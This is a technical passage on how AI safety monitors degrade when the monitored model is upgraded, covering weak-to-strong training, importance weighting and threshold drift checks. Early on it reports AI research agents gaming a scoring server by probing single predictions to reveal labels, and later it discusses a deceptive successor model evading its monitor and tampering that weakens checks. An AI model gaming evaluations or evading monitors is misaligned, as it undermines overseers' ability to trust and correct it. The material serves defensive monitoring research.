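AI agents found the method with the highest PGR of the experiments covered here. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The student's main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

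The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new data. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. Some also cheated, for example by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

Tests on other tasks better indicate how useful the methods are. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method used in that trial as the agents' most effective,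 but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78.

That method is still interesting for monitoring because it tries to model the teacher's systematic errors. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and how consistent the strong model's answers are across prompts. It then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's answer using Bayes' rule.

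Suppose the strong model gives a transcript a 70% chance of being bad, and the old monitor didn't flag it. The monitor flags 5% of harmless transcripts of this kind and misses 60% of bad ones. The probability that the transcript is bad is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.6}{0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.60$$

If the monitor missed only 10% of bad transcripts of this kind, the probability would be 0.20. The method trains the student on these corrected probabilities, uses the student's predictions to improve the estimates, and repeats. Because it estimates the teacher's error rates without true labels, it depends heavily on the strong model's initial predictions being informative. Wen and colleagues think the method went wrong on Sonnet 4 because the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels.

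The agents also had true labels, which developers of monitors usually lack after an upgrade. They found their methods by checking hundreds of hours of experiments against those labels.

### How well the analogy fits monitoring

Yao and colleagues' experiments resemble safety monitoring. Their models picked the more harmless of two replies to a prompt, and better teachers produced better students, as their theory suggests. But the models were versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, the largest with roughly 1.5 billion parameters. Choosing between two replies is also easier than finding one bad transcript among thousands, where the monitor has no alternative reply to compare it with.

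The old monitor's mistakes on a new model are also likely to be more systematic than those in the experiments. Burns and colleagues trained their supervisors on one half of a dataset and had them label the other half. An old monitor is trained on the predecessor's text but has to label the successor's, so its mistakes will probably cluster where the two models differ. The mistakes can follow a pattern as simple as prompt length, which caused Kramár and colleagues' probe to fail even without a model upgrade.

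Burns and colleagues tested the effect of such patterns by creating sets of labels with the same overall error rate but different patterns of mistakes. When the mistakes fell on the longest examples, students learned to copy them much faster than they copied a real weak model's mistakes. When the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training. In the most extreme test, each prompt stated the weak model's answer, so students could imitate it trivially. PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

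They also found, more encouragingly, that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, despite having more capacity to do so. But those supervisors were fine-tuned language models, whose mistakes may be complicated. The mistakes of a linear probe can be much easier to reproduce. In another test, the supervisor was a linear classifier that used some of the same features as the student, and the student hardly improved on it.

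If a developer keeps a frozen probe after a fine-tune and uses its raw scores to train a new linear probe on the same activations, the new probe can reproduce the old one exactly, with no improvement. A text classifier would probably be a better teacher for a probe, because its mistakes depend on different features. Goel and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and Cai, found that students gain more from teachers whose strengths complement their own.

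The problem is worse because misbehaviour is rare. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, if a student were trained on the monitor's original alarms, more than 99% of its positive examples would be mislabelled. Shire and Kim found that false alarms often fall on harmless prompts with alarming wording, so the student might mostly learn to recognise that wording. Random false alarms would do limited harm, given enough data. Having people or a stronger monitor check the flagged transcripts before training would remove most of the wrong labels, but it would not catch misbehaviour that the original monitor missed.

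Even perfectly accurate labels may not be enough if they cover only obvious cases. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with true labels, and the models did no better on hard puzzles than they had without fine-tuning. But on the language benchmarks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on harder ones. An old monitor is most likely to be right about crude misbehaviour, and it is unclear whether a student trained on its correct labels would also learn to recognise subtle sabotage.

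A student made from the successor also shares its origins with the model it monitors, so if the successor doesn't recognise that an action leaks private data, the student may not either. Worse, the successor may have learned to conceal certain behaviour, and the student may deliberately let that behaviour pass. Burns and colleagues state that their wider plan assumes base models are not deceptive, but a developer who starts from the successor after its later training can't rely on that assumption. Starting from the base model, or from another developer's model, reduces the risk but may produce a student that understands the successor's work less well.

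The confidence loss and the agents' label-correction method both make this problem harder to manage, because they give more weight to the strong model's predictions where it disagrees with the old monitor. This helps if the strong model is honest and more accurate, but if it is dishonest, the new monitor can learn to miss transcripts that the old one correctly flagged. The developer can limit the damage by keeping the old monitor running and reviewing any transcript that either monitor flags. The combined false-positive rate is then at most the sum of the two monitors' rates.

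## Estimating a monitor's error rate from the older model's data

A developer about to switch models usually has labelled transcripts from the old model and few or none from the new one. The developer can find the monitor's error rate on the old transcripts by counting its mistakes. Statisticians have several ways to use such a count to estimate the rate in a different population, and researchers have tried most of them on language models. Those trials mostly estimated how good a model's answers were rather than how often a monitor failed, but the mathematics is the same.

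### Reweighting old transcripts

Let $e(x, y)$ be 1 if the monitor is wrong about a transcript with prompt $x$ and response $y$, and 0 if it is right. Suppose users send both models the same prompts. The error rate on the new model is an average over the new model's responses. Multiplying and dividing by the old model's probabilities turns it into an average over the old model's responses:

$$\sum_{x,y} P(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)\,e(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x)\,p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\underbrace{\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}}_{w(x,y)}\,e(x,y)$$

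The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. The developer multiplies each old error by its weight and takes the average.

For example, suppose the old model answers a prompt tersely 80% of the time and at length 20%, while the new model does each half the time. The monitor misjudges 5% of terse answers and 20% of long ones, so its error rate on the old model is 8%. Terse answers get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and long ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 12.5%, which is the monitor's error rate on the new model.

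The developer needs both models' probabilities for every old response, and can get them by running each model over the text and multiplying the token probabilities. The comparison is harder if the models use different tokenizers. If the prompts also change, the weight must include another factor, $P_{\text{new}}(x)/P_{\text{old}}(x)$, which nobody knows before release. The labels must still be right for the new model, and if the monitor is a probe, it must score the old text again using the new model's activations. The old model must also be able to produce every response the new one can, so that $p_{\text{old}}$ is never zero where $p_{\text{new}}$ is positive.

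The overall error rate says little about a monitor when misbehaviour is rare. The true-positive rate needs a ratio of two weighted sums, in which $b_i$ is 1 for a bad transcript and $a_i$ is 1 for one the monitor flagged:

$$\text{TPR}_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i\,b_i\,a_i}{\sum_i w_i\,b_i}$$

Only the bad transcripts count here, so the estimate rests on far fewer cases than the size of the old collection suggests.

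### Why long responses defeat it

If a few transcripts have enormous weights, they decide the result and the rest hardly matter. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Equal weights give $n_{\text{eff}} = n$. If one weight dwarfs all the others, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to 1.

A response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Suppose that sum follows a normal distribution with variance $v$. Importance weights average 1 under the old model, which forces the mean of $\log w$ to be $-v/2$. The average of $w^2$ is then $e^{-v + 2v} = e^v$, and the effective share of the sample is

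$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx \frac{1}{e^v} = e^{-v}$$

If each token independently adds 0.01 to the variance, the two models are very similar, and their probabilities for a typical token differ by about 10%.

| Response length | $v$ | Effective share | What 10,000 transcripts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1 | 37% | 3,679 |
| 500 tokens | 5 | 0.67% | 67 |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 0.0045% | less than 1 |

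If 100 of the 10,000 transcripts were bad, the estimate of the true-positive rate at 500 tokens would be based on the equivalent of less than one bad transcript.

Effective sample size is a somewhat pessimistic measure because it depends on the variance, which a few rare, large weights can dominate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that an accurate estimate takes roughly $e^D$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. With normal log-weights, $D = v/2$, which halves the exponent but still leaves the method impractical for agents. At the same log-weight variance of 0.01 per token, a 5,000-token transcript has $D = 25$, which requires about 70 billion transcripts.

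Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning have the same problem, because they often train on text from a slightly older copy of the model. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of the full weight grows exponentially with length, and that the common fix, averaging over the length, introduces a bias. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) compares other shortcuts. Using each token's own ratio keeps the variance low but ignores how likely the new model was to reach that point in the text. Multiplying the ratios only up to the current token corrects for this exactly, with less variance than the full product. A developer could use that version for a monitor that scores a transcript step by step, since its score at step 10 doesn't depend on step 50, though it would help mainly with early steps and do little for late ones.

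Importance weighting works when someone designs the sampling model for the purpose. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model answers a given request harmfully, even if it does so only once in 10,000 attempts. They added a vector to the model's activations that made harmful answers more likely, sampled from this altered model, and weighted the results to recover the original model's rate. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they could blend the two models' token probabilities or have the altered model write only the opening tokens. In the second case, the original model writes the remaining tokens, so they all have a probability ratio of 1. Their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

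A developer could use this method to collect the successor's own misbehaviour and test the monitor on it. Someone would still have to label the results, which would mainly show the kinds of harm that the added vector encourages. A predecessor offers none of the method's advantages, because nobody built it to resemble the successor or to misbehave more often.

### A test on real model logs

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to estimate the quality of other models' answers from Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They treated GPT-5's scores as the truth. For the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the effective share was 0.7%, so the collection was worth about 35 answers. The share was similar, at 0.6%, when they changed only the 70B model's system prompt.

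For a copy of the same model with the same prompt, every weight should have been 1 and the share 100%, but the share was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the shortfall came from mismatched tokenization and inconsistent results from the service that supplied the probabilities. A developer that runs both models on its own machines should get less noisy probabilities, so 0.7% may be too pessimistic for that case.

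They then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective share for the 405B model to 82%. But when they used the smoothed weights to rank five systems, they ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Smoothing had evened out the weights without adding any of the answers that the larger model tends to give. Only 19% of the old answers fell in the region that held 90% of the 405B model's answers. A high effective sample size is therefore reassuring only if it is calculated from the original weights.

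The alternative was to collect each system's answers to the prompts and score them with a cheap judge calibrated on some of GPT-5's scores. This put 94% of pairs in the right order. Importance weighting comes from fields such as medicine, where trying out the new policy may be impossible or dangerous. With language models, getting responses from the new model is cheap, but labelling them is expensive.

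Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach to forecast misbehaviour in new models by having them continue old conversations. Across 60 forecasts for three GPT-5 releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't reproduce the production environment, including the tools the model could use. Using the older model's conversations contributed much less to the error. If the simulation had reproduced the environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

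This suggests a developer can often reuse old prompts safely. But a language model supplied every label, before and after release, so any kind of misbehaviour it failed to recognise would be missing from both the forecast and the check.

### Behaviour the predecessor never showed

Suppose a million of the new model's transcripts would contain 200 bad ones. Of these, 100 are of a familiar kind, and the monitor catches 80 of them. The other 100 are of a kind the old model never produced, and the monitor misses them all, so its true-positive rate is 40%. The old model's bad transcripts are all of the familiar kind, so adding more of them brings the weighted estimate closer to 80% and makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

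A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the condition that the old model can produce everything the new one does may technically hold, but this makes no practical difference. If the old model would show the new behaviour once in a billion responses, a collection of a million will almost certainly contain no example. If it does contain one, that transcript will have an enormous weight and ruin the estimate.

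The average of the weights under the old model equals the share of the new model's responses that the old model can produce, so it falls below 1 when the new model gives responses that the old model cannot. In this example the shortfall is 0.0001, which is too small to detect with 10,000 transcripts of 500 tokens, because chance alone moves the average by about 0.12.

### Doubly robust estimation

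The developer can combine old labels with new responses. Suppose a second model, trained on the old labels, predicts the probability $\hat e(x, y)$ that the monitor is wrong about a transcript. The developer has the new model answer the old prompts, giving responses $y_i'$, and averages the predictions for them. The old transcripts then provide a correction, because their labels show how far the predictions were off:

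$$\hat E_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat e(x_i, y_i') + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left[e(x_i, y_i) - \hat e(x_i, y_i)\right]$$

If the predictions average 3% on the new responses and the weighted correction is one percentage point, the estimate is 4%.

The method is called doubly robust because accurate predictions can make up for inaccurate weights, and vice versa. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of transcript, the correction averages zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the correction cancels the predictions' average error on the new model. But *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) warns that in practice, often neither is accurate.

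With a new language model, the weights are likely to fail for the reasons above, so the estimate has to rely on the predictions. Landesberg and Narayan found that the doubly robust method ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for the new answers alone, although they had expected it to do better. The weighted term had mostly added noise. For behaviour the old model never showed, the correction contains no examples, so the estimate depends entirely on how $\hat e$ extrapolates. A developer who could predict the monitor's mistakes on such behaviour would do better to use those predictions to fix the monitor.

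### When only the rate of misbehaviour changes

The problem becomes much easier if the new model misbehaves in the same ways as the old one, only more or less often. Statisticians call this label shift. A disease can become more common in winter without its symptoms changing, for example. The monitor's true- and false-positive rates then stay the same, and the developer can solve the equation for the alarm rate to get the new share of bad transcripts:

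$$\hat\pi = \frac{P(\text{alarm}) - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extended the idea to classifiers with any number of classes. The paper states three conditions. The examples within each class must look the same as before, every class in the new data must appear in the old data, and the classifier's table of errors must be invertible. With two classes, the last condition means only that the true- and false-positive rates must differ.

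Saerens and colleagues (2002), whom Lipton and colleagues name among their forerunners, adjusted the scores themselves. Suppose a score $s$ is a correct probability of misbehaviour when the old share is $\pi_0$. If the share changes to $\pi_1$, the correct odds become

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

If misbehaviour falls from 1% to 0.25% of transcripts, a monitor score of 0.30 should fall to about 0.10. One method for estimating an unknown new share starts with a guess, adjusts all the scores to match it, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

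Both corrections assume that the monitor's error rates haven't changed, which is exactly what the developer wants to find out. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, the monitor's rates were 80% and 1% before the upgrade, and alarms then fell to about 540. The formula gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{0.00054 - 0.01}{0.80 - 0.01} \approx -1.2\%$$

A negative share is impossible, so in this case the developer would know that something had changed. Other changes would produce a wrong but believable answer. If the false-positive rate had risen to 1.1% and the true-positive rate had halved, the formula would give 0.13%, thirteen times the real share of 0.01%.

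*Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a language-model judge that reported no failures in a batch of transcripts from a deployed agent. The paper concludes that such a result does not bound the true failure rate without independent human labels.

A judge's error rates can differ a great deal between the models it evaluates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then corrected the results with one set of error rates for both models. The table shows Youden's $J$ (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) and the estimated difference in accuracy in percentage points.

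| Subject and judge | $J$ on Gemma | $J$ on Qwen | True difference, Gemma minus Qwen | Estimate with shared error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −21.8 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −8.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −5.7 |

In all four cases, the 95% interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. The maths results are more worrying, because the judges seemed about equally good on both models and the correction still went wrong. The correction divides any mismatch in the error rates by $J$, so a weak judge magnifies it. These results show that a judge's error rates may not carry over from one model to another, so that assumption needs testing. They don't predict what an upgrade would do to a safety monitor, because the two models come from different families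 and the judges were marking exam answers.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing a calibration learned on an older model with 50 to 200 true labels from each new model. In their experiment, a calibration learned on the 70B model's answers remained accurate on average for the 405B model. It failed for a system they had told to be unhelpful, whose answers the judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test of this size can detect a large shift in an average score, but not a change in how the monitor handles one transcript in 10,000.

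### Adding a few true labels

Once the developer has some true labels for the new model's transcripts, it no longer needs to assume that anything carried over from the old model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines a small labelled sample with automatic labels for a much larger one. The method resembles the doubly robust estimate, but its correction comes from the new model's own transcripts and needs no importance weights.

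Let $z$ be the true label, $f$ the automatic label, $n$ the number of transcripts with both, and $N$ the number with only the automatic one. The estimate of the average true label is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_i - \lambda f_i\right)$$

In the original version, $\lambda = 1$. The first term is then the automatic labels' answer, and the second adds the average mistake they made on the labelled sample. The 95% interval is

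$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-z}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-z}$ is the variance of the automatic labels' mistakes and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the labels themselves. If the mistakes are rare, the interval is narrow. *PPI++* (2023) chooses $\lambda$ from the data, so that useless automatic labels get a value near 0 and the estimate falls back on the true labels. The method therefore essentially never does worse than using the true labels alone.

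Suppose a developer runs a new model on tasks designed to tempt it into misbehaving, and 102,000 transcripts pass the monitor without an alarm. To find out how many are bad, the developer has people label 2,000 of them at random and has a separate language-model judge label all of them. On the 2,000 transcripts with both labels, the results are:

| | People say bad | People say harmless |
|---|---|---|
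| Judge says bad | 60 | 20 |
| Judge says harmless | 40 | 1,880 |

People rated 5.0% of the transcripts as bad and the judge rated 4.0% as bad, so the judge's estimate was one percentage point too low. The judge rated 4.3% of the other 100,000 transcripts as bad.

| Method | Share of unflagged transcripts that are bad | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 4.3% | ±0.13 points, ignoring the judge's mistakes |
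| 2,000 human labels alone | 5.0% | ±0.96 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 4.3% + 1.0% = 5.3% | ±0.77 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 0.715$ | 5.2% | ±0.73 points |

The last row uses the best value of $\lambda$ for these data. An interval this narrow would take about 3,460 human labels without the judge, so using the judge saved roughly 1,460 labels.

The monitor therefore missed about 5,300 bad transcripts. If another 10,600 of the transcripts it flagged are bad, its true-positive rate on the new model is 10,600/15,900, or about 67%. Uncertainty in the number of missed transcripts alone gives a range of 64% to 70% for this rate.

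The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but the labelled transcripts must be a random sample from the same population as the others, so labels from the predecessor can't be used. These intervals also require the sample to contain a reasonable number of bad transcripts. In ordinary traffic with 60 missed cases per million, 2,000 labelled transcripts would contain none of them about 89% of the time. If the judge also missed that kind of behaviour, the estimate would be zero with no margin of error.

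Estimates can be wrong even with plenty of labels. When Fiedler collected separate labels for each model, the estimated difference in biology had the right sign but was 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and most of the intervals excluded the true value.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on the savings. Let $b$ be the share of cases the evaluated model gets right, or handles safely, and let $A$ be the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the truth. Their result is:

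$$\text{if } 0.5 \le A \le b, \text{ then } \rho^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ and the saving is at most } \frac{1}{1-\rho^2} \le 2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. A saving of 2 means that half as many true labels give the same precision. The theorem covers yes-or-no verdicts, cases sampled at random, and any unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and the true labels. More verdicts can't raise the limit. For judges that give graded scores, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference, though not for every unbiased method.

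The condition $A \le b$ means the judge is wrong at least as often as the model it evaluates. Dorner and colleagues had in mind new models that outperform every available judge. In their tests on two benchmarks with 2024 models, yes-or-no verdicts cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

In safety monitoring, the condition usually holds for another reason. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, the model is "right" 99.99% of the time. A judge that flags 1% of harmless transcripts agrees with the truth only about 99% of the time, so $A$ is below $b$ however intelligent the judge is. With TPR and FPR as the judge's rates and $q$ as the share of all transcripts it flags,

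$$\rho^2 = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})^2}{q(1-q)}$$

For a judge that catches 80% of bad transcripts and flags 1% of harmless ones, $\rho^2$ is 0.006. Using the judge multiplies the effective number of true labels by 1.006, so 10,000 true labels would give about the same precision as 10,060 without it.

The saving can be larger only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than there are bad transcripts. If the number of mistakes is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the number of bad transcripts, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$. In the worked example, the judge made 60 mistakes and there were 100 bad transcripts per million, so the limit was 3.3 and the saving at most 1.75. A judge that still catches 80% of the bad transcripts but flags only ten harmless ones per million makes 30 mistakes, which raises the limit to 6.7 and the actual saving to about 3.5.

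A high rate of agreement with the truth is almost no evidence that a judge will save labels. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the truth on 99.99% of transcripts and save none. Dorner and colleagues mention better sampling as one way around the limit, such as sending people a larger share of the suspicious transcripts. But they found that even then, a judge at the frontier rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

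### What needs no new labels

The false-positive rate is the easiest to estimate. The developer runs the new model on stored prompts known to be harmless and counts the alarms. With 10,000 prompts and a rate near 1%, the result is accurate to about 0.2 percentage points. All the alarms are false if the monitor judges prompts, but a few may be genuine if it judges the model's conduct, because a model can misbehave on a harmless request. Misbehavior on one prompt in 10,000 would hardly affect a measured rate of 1%, but it could account for a fifth of a rate of 0.05%. The stored prompts also have to resemble what users will send, as Alpman and Altun's false alarms on XSTest showed.

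For a monitor that judges prompts, testing it on old harmful prompts also gives its true-positive rate on familiar kinds of harm. Shire and Kim used this method to measure the drop in detection between the two Mistral-7B releases.

Old labels and unlabelled new transcripts aren't enough to estimate how often a monitor misses new behaviour. Two new models could write exactly the same transcripts and set off exactly the same alarms, with some of the unflagged transcripts containing an action the old model never took. That action could be harmless for one model, while for the other it quietly copies private data to a place where outsiders can read it. The developer's records would be identical, so any formula would give the same estimate for both models, even though the monitor's true miss rates differ. Lipton and colleagues make the general point that the task is impossible without assumptions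 about how the data changed.

With labelled transcripts from the new model, a developer can at least put an upper limit on the chance that the next transcript will contain a new kind of failure. The classic Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of transcripts. If 5,000 transcripts include three kinds of failure that each appeared once, the estimate is 0.06%. Developers tend to check such a figure repeatedly and stop testing when it looks low enough, which makes an ordinary confidence limit too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks. On real transcripts from coding agents, it was also tighter than limits based on Good–Turing. The method can use a cheap judge's labels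 in place of some of the true labels, but not all of them, and it doesn't count failures that the reviewers don't recognise.

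## Detecting and repairing a degraded monitor

A developer who kept the prompts used to set a monitor's threshold can run several checks after an upgrade without labelling anything. These checks are good at detecting changes in the false-positive rate, but the developer needs known bad cases to detect changes in the true-positive rate.

How to check a monitor after an upgrade depends on the monitor's input. A probe's score for a stored prompt can change because the new model produces new activations. An unchanged text classifier gives stored text the same score as before, so replaying old transcripts through it can't show whether it works on the new model. To check a monitor that judges responses, the developer has to have the new model answer the stored prompts and then run the monitor on the new answers.

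### Counting alarms on stored prompts

The easiest check is to count how many stored harmless prompts the monitor flags. If it flagged 10 of 1,000 before the model upgrade and flags 150 now, it has clearly degraded.

Smaller changes are harder to see because so few harmless prompts trigger an alarm. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for planning the size of the set. To measure a false-positive rate of about $p$ with a relative error of at most $r$, at 95% confidence, a developer needs roughly

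$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

| False-positive rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 prompts | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |

With 1,000 prompts, a true rate of 1% can look like anything from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

The result also depends on which harmless prompts the developer kept. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, its false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%. But the number of safe XSTest prompts it flagged, which only sound dangerous, more than doubled. A developer should therefore keep prompts like these in a separate set and count the false positives on them separately.

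For agents, the developer should count false alarms per task, since they add up over many steps. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false-positive rate at each of ten independent steps gives at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless tasks.

### Estimating the rate from all the scores

When a monitor flags 1% of 1,000 stored prompts, the count depends on about ten of them. Shire and Kim's "estimated-rate check" uses the scores of all 1,000. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the stored harmless prompts' scores on the old model, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same quantities on the new one. Treating both sets of scores as bell curves, the check estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed at the old threshold $\tau$:

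$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\left(\dfrac{\tau - \mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)}{1 - \Phi\left(\dfrac{\tau - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)}$$

The numerator is the estimated new rate and the denominator is the estimated old rate. The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose the threshold is 2.33, the mean falls from 0 to −0.5, and the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2. The threshold is now $(2.33 + 0.5)/1.2 \approx 2.36$ standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated rate is 0.92%, compared with 0.99% before. $G$ is 0.93, and the check correctly raises no alarm. If the harmful scores shifted and stretched in the same way, the true-positive rate would fall only from 75% to 74%.

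A general test for a change in the scores would raise an alarm here, even though the change doesn't matter at the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of scores below each possible value before and after the update, and takes the largest difference, which is about 19 percentage points in this example. With 1,000 prompts on each side, any difference above about 6 points is statistically significant.

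### How well the cheap checks work

Shire and Kim tested these checks on 156 combinations of an update, a dataset and a layer, mostly from updates that turned a base model into an assistant. They called a combination damaged if the false-positive rate on separate harmless prompts had at least doubled or at least halved. On average, about 103 of the 156 were damaged.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
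|---|---|---|
| Count alarms on stored harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimate the rate from the mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Recompute AUROC on stored labelled prompts | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC check used Duan's criteria, which give a warning when AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. It flagged only two of the 156 combinations because the updates had moved the scores without much changing their order. A developer who relied on it would have missed nearly all the damage.

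The general test found slightly more of the damage than the estimated-rate check but gave about 24 needless warnings instead of five. The difference would matter more if most updates were harmless. If only 10 of 100 updates caused damage and the checks were as accurate as in the table, the estimated-rate check would give about nine correct warnings and nine needless ones, while the general test would give about ten correct and 41 needless.

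Counting alarms and estimating the rate work about equally well and can use the same scores, so a developer could do both. The estimate can fail on particular models. In the update from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version, it detected on average only one of about three damaged layers. It did better on Shire and Kim's controlled fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, flagging 95.9% of the damaged cases and correctly clearing 98.8% of the undamaged ones.

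Comparing the two models' activations directly is less useful. The activations of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale, but the probe's false-positive rate still more than tripled.

### Predicting which monitors will fail

Duan tried to predict how much AUROC a probe would lose on an updated model before anyone ran it there. The predictors used the kind of update, what the probe detects, the layer it reads, its accuracy on the old model, and how far apart the two classes' activations were. Duan compared them with lookup tables that predict the average loss in similar past cases. The results table shows rank correlations between predicted and actual losses.

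| What the predictor had not seen in training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The particular update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| The whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| What the probe detects | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| The model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The learned predictors helped most with unfamiliar kinds of update and least with an unfamiliar model, though Duan studied only two models. A developer who could check only 30% of the monitors would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large AUROC drops by following the predictions than by using the simpler methods. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which monitors to check first, not as a substitute for checking.

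Shire and Kim's results show a bigger limitation, which is that a predictor of lost AUROC isn't designed to detect when a threshold no longer fits. Since rescoring stored prompts takes little work, predictions are probably most useful for deciding which monitors should get expensive human labels.

### Keeping a private set of bad cases

A developer can measure how much misbehaviour the monitor catches by testing it on a set of known bad cases after every model upgrade. Checks on harmless prompts don't measure this. If the monitor judges prompts, the developer can reuse the same bad prompts and labels each time. If it judges what the model does, the developer needs situations that are likely to make the new model misbehave, and someone has to label what it does in them.

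The developer should keep this set private, partly so that it doesn't end up in a model's training data. One of the public datasets Shire and Kim used for safety fine-tuning contained some of their test prompts. By the end of the longest run, the model had trained on conversations containing 7.9% of the harmless test prompts. The developer should also protect the set, the stored harmless prompts and the update itself from tampering, because someone who controls any of them may be able to weaken a monitor without setting off the quick checks.

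A monitor that catches every bad case in a test may still miss others. If it misses a share $m$ of bad cases, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$, or roughly $e^{-mn}$. This chance falls to 5% when $mn$ is about 3, so a monitor that catches all $n$ cases has a miss rate of at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence.

| Bad cases, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate |
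|---|---|
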